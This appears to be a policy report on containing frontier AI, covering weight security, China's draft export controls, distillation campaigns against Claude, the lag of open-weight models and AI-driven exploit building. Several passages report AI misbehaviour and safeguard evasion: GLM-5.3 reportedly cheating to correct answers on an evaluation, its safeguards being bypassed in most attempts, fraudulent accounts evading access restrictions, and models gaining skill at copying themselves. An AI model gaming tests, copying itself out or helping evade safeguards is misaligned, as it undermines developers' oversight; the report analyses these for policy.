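Above all, MIRI's comparison shows costs falling fast among models from 2023 to 2025, even though nearly every leading language model was already a transformer by then. The comparison does little to explain why costs fell, but a government deciding how long a control will last mainly needs to know how fast they fall. For that purpose, a rate near ten is a more sensible planning assumption than three, even though the evidence for it is poor.

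Scale could still matter for future discoveries. Some look unimpressive in small experiments and prove useful only in large ones, so a developer without much compute may never find them. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow progress in algorithms. This supports the hope behind MIRI's draft treaty that a cap on training would also slow the research that could make the cap obsolete.

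### What a newcomer can read and what it must learn

A newcomer to AI can learn a great deal from published work. Patel and Han rebuilt several years of progress from open recipes and public text. One of the models they used was OLMo 2, whose developers had published tested settings for small versions.

A recipe is not always enough, though. When Patel and Han followed the GPT-3 recipe, training became unstable on one of the text collections. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with an older method when they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Another research group found settings that almost closed the gap between that method and the usual one. Somebody has to know which settings to try, and people often learn this from training runs that go wrong.

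Researchers also have tacit knowledge, meaning skill they haven't written down. In AI, much of it is probably knowledge of what doesn't work. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described how many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A company learns which ones disappoint by paying for large experiments, and it has little reason to publish the results. A rival that hires one of its researchers may avoid repeating the mistakes, much as American mill owners gained more from British artisans than from drawings.

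### Where researchers work and how they move

More of the world's leading AI researchers work in the United States than took their first degree there. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the American think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Among the top fifth of researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

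The American share is shrinking. Three years earlier, 59% of this group had worked in the United States and only 11% in China. The survey is old by AI standards, and it counts people who publish, so it may miss many people building the most advanced models. But DeepSeek's staff fit the trend. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind its papers had never studied or worked outside China, so a foreign government could not have kept their skills from DeepSeek by refusing them visas.

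Researchers also move easily between companies. All eight Google employees who introduced the transformer have left the company at some point, several to found competitors. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. Britain enforces some, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such agreements to keep some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year.

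Companies have also become more secretive since OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back important papers on generative AI for six months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and every company delayed publishing its discoveries by six months, rivals would pay about three times as much to reproduce a capability as they otherwise would. One company's secrecy must have a much smaller effect, because others may publish the same idea or find it themselves.

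Governments have started to restrict people too. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. While it was in force, the American directive of June 2026 barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's two newest models. Such restrictions can easily backfire in a field with so many foreign researchers, because a country that makes them unwelcome may drive them and their tacit knowledge to a competitor.

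Knowledge of AI is also hard to confine, since a researcher can pass on a useful setting in a single message. But researchers who leave cannot take the computing cluster with them, and most of what they know about large training runs is of little use without one. Controls on people are therefore likely to work best against rivals who are already short of chips.

### When AI does the research

A shortage of researchers would be a weaker barrier if AI systems could do their work. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. They ask whether this loop could keep speeding up without more people or chips.

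The answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* the pace at which it improves, and *C* the capability of AI models. Progress accelerates by itself if

*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product that follows is AI's contribution. It multiplies how much a more capable model speeds up research by how much the model improves with better algorithms. Even full automation of research would not guarantee an acceleration, since the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

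Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index to calculate when the loop of AI speeding up AI research would sustain itself. They find that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation and see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

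Reports from inside the companies are weak evidence, because employees may misjudge how much time AI saves them and their employers profit from impressive claims. Cunningham and colleagues list what developers could publish instead, such as how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how close the loop of AI improving AI is to sustaining itself.

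Followers can reproduce a capability even if the loop does not sustain itself. They need to find a route to something that already exists, and they can measure each attempt against the leader's test scores. AI should be better at this than at choosing which new ideas to pursue, where Cunningham and colleagues think a lack of "taste" might hold it back. Similarly, Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data seem to have come from trying options and keeping whatever worked, which automated researchers could do.

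Those attempts still take compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if capable AI is of little use without large experiments, a shortage of compute will limit research no matter how many AI researchers there are. AI would then make research depend less on the supply of people and more on the supply of chips. That would benefit the United States, which has many more chips than China but depends heavily on researchers who grew up in China.

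Leading companies can refuse to let rivals use their best models for AI research. Anthropic, for example, has reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. But a company can't cut off access to a model once it has released the weights. Once open-weight models can run experiments on their own, a developer with plenty of chips but few experts could use them to provide much of the expertise it lacks, and bans on researchers traveling or publishing would do little to stop it.

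## Copying models: weights and distillation

A rival can gain an AI capability without repeating the research behind it, either by copying a finished model's weights, if it can get them, or by training its own model on the finished model's answers. Copying the weights gives an exact duplicate at almost no cost. Training on the answers costs more and gives a worse result, but a rival can try it with any model that is on sale.

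### One copy and a million users

Take a model with one trillion parameters, as developers call the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each takes up one byte, the file is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or one terabyte, and fits on a portable drive. A byte is eight bits, so a connection that carries one gigabit a second can send the file in

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds,

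or about 2.2 hours.

Running the copy takes expensive hardware. The chips have to hold the weights in their own fast memory, because reading them from a disc for every word would be too slow. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13. It needs extra memory for the conversations it is processing, and servers usually hold eight chips, so 16 is a more practical minimum. Buying 16 H100s costs about $500,000, but renting them at $2 an hour each costs about $1,500 for a weekend. Users can compress the weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, so that the model fits on seven chips.

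The cost grows with the number of users. Suppose 16 chips can handle 200 conversations at once (an invented figure). A company with a million simultaneous users would then need 80,000 chips, costing about $2.5 billion. Copying the file onto each new server would still cost almost nothing.

Controls on chips can therefore limit how widely someone uses a copied model, but they can't do much to stop someone from running a single copy. A government might need thousands of copies to search all of a rival's software for flaws, but a criminal group planning one attack might need only one. A foreign data centre just under the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies could run more than 40.

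### A release cannot be undone

Every download of an open-weight model is a complete copy that works without the developer. Whoever has it can run it offline, duplicate it or pass it on. The developer can delete the original file and forbid further use, but it has no list of the copies and cannot access them. If the developer later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

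A licence still restrains companies that fear a lawsuit, and most people eventually move to newer models. But as with encryption software, these limits have the least effect on the people a government most wants to stop. In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If the hackers ran it on their own machines, DeepSeek could not have cut them off.

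A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is can host it for a few months before publishing the weights, but it cannot recall the weights once they are published. Zhipu took some similar precautions with GLM-5.3, reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before making it open-weight in August 2026.

Publishing models also helps defenders. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes an alliance that Nvidia announced in July to develop open security tools. Its members argue that security teams need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because organisations that run their own models need chips, but a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company might well agree with it. This benefit is a reason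 to publish many models, but a weaker reason to publish one whose most dangerous ability takes months to defend against.

### Theft

Weights can also leave a developer without its permission. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out five levels of security, according to the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
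|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

RAND concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. It advised companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer employees access to them, and pay outsiders to test the defences. Limiting the number of systems conflicts with selling the model, because a company with millions of customers has to run copies on thousands of servers and protect them all.

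The weights are easier to protect because the file is so large. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had limited the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, for example, the one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to send instead of 2.2 hours, which would give the company time to notice. Many customers could still use the model, because ordinary answers are only a few thousand bytes long.

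People with legitimate access can leak weights too. Meta gave Llama-1's weights to approved researchers, and someone then posted them online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Models have also become better at tasks relevant to copying themselves to other computers, so developers may increasingly have to guard against the models as well as people.

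How far a stolen model spreads depends on what the thief does with it. A state that steals a leading model gains an advantage over everyone who lacks it, so it has a reason to keep the weights secret. The developer loses exclusive control, but terrorists may be no closer to having the model. Someone who posts stolen weights online damages containment as much as a developer that publishes them.

### China's draft controls

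Security can protect weights only if the developer wants to keep them private. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, which has won them trust and users around the world but cost them some revenue, according to ChinaTalk (2026). A government that wants to contain such models has to restrict publication. The United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce its general export control on weights, but China proposed its own in October 2026.

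On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three conditions:

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
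|---|---|
| At least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training | None, by Epoch AI's estimates; the largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max |
| In the global top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The limit on parameters affects Chinese developers far more than the limit on training compute. Many of their models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a small part of the model for each token, or word fragment. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. It would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, nearly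 five times as many as Alibaba reported using for Qwen3. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid the parameter limit by designing a slightly smaller model, although the model might still qualify through its ranking.

The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what the government calls "core data" and require a licence to export those trained on "important data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Technology for finding software flaws would need a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

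The exemptions are broad. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, which is sensible because a licence couldn't recall it. Companies could also let foreigners use restricted models through apps, websites and connections to other software without an export licence. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but companies that own the computers could get an automatic licence. The commerce ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases. In answers published by IT Home, a Chinese technology site, it said that companies could basically export as soon as they filed. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, considers it unclear what this would mean in practice.

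One requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register with the commerce ministry before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or transferring control of it to a foreign owner. It must also register exports begun but not completed by 16 October. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be meant to cover open-weight releases.

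### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal described the catalogue as a draft. The ministry does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Registration therefore remains compulsory, and the proposed licences and prohibitions are not yet in force.

Registration has not stopped open releases. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a Chinese state-media account's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published their models and licensed them abroad within a week of the announcement. The account has an interest in making the process look easy, but any foreign developer could check whether the models were available.

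Some companies have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. The draft rules may have prompted these decisions, but Alibaba also earns more if customers have to pay for access. Companies also have a reason to publish early. According to ChinaTalk, a company can avoid needing a licence for a very large model by publishing it before the rules are final.

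### What the draft is for

The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to keep AI safe and under human control. Like American supporters of containment, it warns that terrorists or other non-state actors could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, instead reads the proposal as a signal from Beijing about industries in which China has a growing advantage. ChinaTalk likewise observes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as those for processing rare earths.

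The draft could also protect Chinese companies' inventions, or keep the companies Chinese. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing later had the deal reversed. Under the draft, such a sale would need an export licence regardless of where the company had its headquarters.

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. That fits Beijing's contradictory signals before the draft. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and stronger control of risks. Webster (2026) concluded in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them.

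The exemption for open releases makes the draft a weak tool for containment. A company would face more obstacles to sharing a restricted model with one foreign cloud provider than to releasing it to everyone. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology is stronger, because the automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones.

How officials use the licences would be better evidence of their purpose than the text is. If they refused to let a company publish a model with strong hacking abilities but allowed a harmless one of the same size, safety would be a good explanation. If they approved open releases automatically but blocked sales to American companies, commercial and political leverage would be a better explanation.

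### How distillation works

Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, others can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The method is often legitimate, since companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models.

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens the teacher chose. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*n*</sub>, training reduces the error

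*L* = −Σ ln *q*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *q* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. A token to which the student gives a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the error. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7.

The student learns more from each answer if its developer can see the probabilities the teacher assigned to the other tokens, because these show which alternatives were nearly as good. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can see all of these probabilities, but companies that sell access to a hosted model usually reveal few or none. They may also hide the model's reasoning, because a student can learn more from the steps than from the result alone.

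This process does not reveal the teacher's weights or how its developer trained it. The student also learns little about subjects the questions did not cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the students were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the students had mostly copied its confident style. Tests of knowledge and reasoning showed little improvement on tasks the training examples did not cover well. The researchers concluded that a better underlying model would help more than further imitation.

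Distillation works much better when the student is already capable and the examples are well chosen. For its 2025 technical report on R1, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One student with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without a teacher, solved 47%.

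R1's student came close to its teacher's performance but did not match it, which is the usual result. A student copies some of the teacher's mistakes and may be too small to learn everything the teacher can do. Its developer also cannot collect answers until the teacher exists, and by the time the student is ready, the teacher's developer may have a better model. A student can sometimes overtake its teacher on a particular task if its developer discards wrong answers, combines several teachers or adds further training. But a developer that wants to lead on all kinds of tasks needs its own research and a lot of computing power.

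Chips still matter even when developers can use distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, and therefore the updates that developers release between flagship models. Limits on computing power have a greater effect on pretraining, the expensive first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities.

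Safeguards may also not carry over in distillation. A student model trained on another model's answers to coding questions may learn to code without learning which requests to refuse. If the student's developer then publishes its weights, anyone can use that coding ability without the supervision the original company applied when selling it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect answers for distillation. Google described similar attempts against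 its Gemini models.

By the summer the numbers were much larger. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, notes that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign known at that point. On 8 September, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the main figures:

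| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

These figures measure how much data the companies allegedly collected, not how much it improved their models. Nearly 200 million exchanges is about 250 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, but many may have been repetitive or useless. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, so some of the exchanges may have served customers directly. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much any campaign improved a model.

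Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies could be telling the truth about K3, since a better architecture would improve the base model and distillation would improve the later training. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the companies' records. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit commercially if governments restrict their Chinese competitors.

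People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's February accusation as part of a long debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of internet text, often without asking its writers. Using false identities to break a contract is easier to condemn, but a student model learns equally well from answers its developer obtained honestly.

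### What the safeguards have achieved

The best evidence that companies can hinder distillation comes from anonymous sources in Reuters' November report, published by The Business Times. One source partly blamed safeguards for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, and another said safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development. If the sources are right, both companies depended on American models more than Moonshot's denial suggests.

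The same report shows the limits of what one company can do. When collecting answers from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to the source. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model perform as well as models with two to three trillion. The safeguards appear to have delayed both companies without stopping either from improving its models.

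### Can distillation be stopped while models are on sale?

Customers who buy a model's answers can use them to train another model. The company selling the answers can forbid this, but it has to recognise customers who do it anyway. Alibaba's alleged campaign used more than 3,500 accounts over about three months, with an average of about 470 exchanges per account each day. No person would type that many questions, but a business that uses Claude in its software might easily send more. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns, checks identities more strictly on the access routes that fraudsters prefer, and is trying to make answers less useful for training. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours.

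Price is unlikely to deter a large company from distilling a model, and a price high enough to stop distillation would drive away most customers first. Exame gives the price of Anthropic's Fable model as $50 per million output tokens. Assuming answers average 2,000 tokens, 200 million of them would cost about $20 million, roughly 4% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run.

Stricter safeguards also inconvenience honest users, such as a programmer who wants to check a model's reasoning, and may drive some of them to open-weight models. Those models can be distilled too, and their developers cannot tell who is doing it.

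Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta suggests that safeguards would work better if all the leading developers adopted them. This should be feasible because there are so few of these companies, although the one with the weakest checks might gain customers. Developers could share information about fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI has asked the government to help with this.

Just Security doubts that defence will be enough, because a company caught distilling loses little more than its accounts. It proposes that the United States first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and then threaten financial sanctions if they continue. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. Listing may also fail to deter distillation. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's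 armed forces, and Anthropic says the company was distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Financial sanctions might have more effect on companies that want foreign customers and investors.

A developer may not need to protect every answer equally. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract hacking abilities from Fable, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Concentrating safeguards on a few dangerous subjects would annoy fewer customers than guarding everything, but the protection would be incomplete, because a model trained on another model's answers about writing and analysing ordinary software gains many of the skills needed for hacking.

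The surest protection against distillation is to keep a model off the market. Rivals cannot collect answers from a model that only the developer's staff use, and they would find it much harder to collect them from one open only to a few vetted partners, as Mythos 5 was. A developer that kept every new model off the market would soon struggle to pay for the next one, but it could still hold back the most dangerous models for some months, which would delay any attempt to distil them.

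## How long the frontier's lead lasts and what it is used for

A developer that withholds a dangerous model gains only the time its rivals need to match the model some other way. The frontier lead is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it appears in models outside the leaders' control. Chip controls, high training costs and secrecy lengthen the lead, while cheaper training, distillation and the release of weights shorten it. In 2026, the lead over open-weight models was between four and seven months by most measurements.

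### Measuring the lead

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to find an older closed model that scored as well as a new open-weight one, then count the time between their release dates (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). On the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60. The method can't show how long open-weight models would take to reach that score, because it only measures their lag behind models they have already matched.

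In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated from its capability index that open-weight models were three months behind the frontier on average. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

A one-month difference in the lag means little, because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margin of error around Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range more than eight months before Kimi's release, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached the top of it three days after. The errors are probably in the same direction for all the models, so the lag is less uncertain than these figures suggest.

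A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know how long the frontier's lead in hacking lasts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had mostly measured lags of six to ten months.

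The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but overall only similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Two measurements from the autumn gave slightly longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to assess GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August.

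| Source | Published | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
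| 80,000 Hours | Autumn 2026 | General, Chinese models only | 6.5 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The lead in hacking seems to have shrunk between 2025 and mid-2026 and then perhaps grown again, but the tests differed. The lag also depends on when someone measures it, because it grows by a month every month until the next open-weight release.

A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable publicly released closed models. The simulated network had no defenders, so even a complete success does not show that a model could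 break into a well-guarded company.

### Where the nine-month figure comes from

A Tom's Hardware article on the delays at Chinese developers in November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lead would grow to "an estimated nine months" if safeguards against distillation slowed those developers further. It starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast, and the article does not say who made it or how it was calculated.

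The forecast is plausible. If Chinese developers are six and a half months behind and their next models slip by two or three months, the lead will reach about nine months, provided American companies keep up their pace.

Tom's Hardware also reports that in late November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. This 18-point gap is twice the gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative scores, so the comparison does not show that the lead has doubled.

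### Why tests can mislead

Public tests probably make the lead look shorter than it is, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a four-month lag on public tests would mean a true lag of nearly eight months.

GLM-5.3's results show how misleading a single public test can be. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Judged by that test alone, the American lead had disappeared. But in an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 got some of its right answers by cheating, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

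Old tests also hide differences, because a test that both models nearly ace cannot show which is better. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure the gap over many years with one set of tests, since every test belongs to a particular era. Most measurements also count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months before then.

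Other testing problems make the lead look longer than it is. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, which may host them badly. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Price also matters to an attacker. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model, though it was much less capable.

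Most importantly, UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards before testing them, which the public cannot do. A criminal may have to choose between an open-weight model that does what he asks and a better model that refuses, so for him the frontier's lead may be very short.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic says that Mythos Preview was the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw) from start to finish without help. It expected other developers to reach the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start.

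Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use the frontier lead as an adaptation buffer. By 22 May, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. This figure doesn't show how many flaws were fixed, and finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix.

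The head start lasted less than five months. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but let only selected security partners use it for two weeks before releasing the weights. In a post on 29 September, researchers at Anthropic wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

Their main evidence is ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time.

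Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe a free competitor as dangerous, and GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview at everything. Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But an attacker needs only a model that can build a working exploit, and the two models seem to be close in that ability.

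Safeguards will not stop attackers from using GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques.

### Five months against the time it takes to fix software

People who find a serious software flaw customarily give the software's maker up to 90 days to release a fix before they make the flaw public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If a Glasswing partner reported a flaw on 22 May, the 90 days ended on 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights became available. Makers who kept to the deadline could therefore have fixed most of the flaws found by 22 May before the weights were available.

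Users still have to install the fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that companies often test a fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that the victim has not fixed.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a partner reported a flaw on the first day, 7 April, and the maker released a fix 90 days later. Users then had 53 days before GLM-5.3's weights arrived. If each user has a constant chance of installing the fix on any given day, the share protected by then is

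1 − e<sup>−53/*m*</sup>,

where *m* is the average installation time in days. With an average of 30 days, about 83% of users would be safe. With an average of a year, which might be realistic for a hospital or a power company, only about 14% would be.

Releasing a fix can help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise. Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration of an attack on a Windows flaw 31 minutes after it started work on the fix, and built eight full exploits from 21 fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could do similar work. It built exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, even if faster installation sometimes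 crashes a system.

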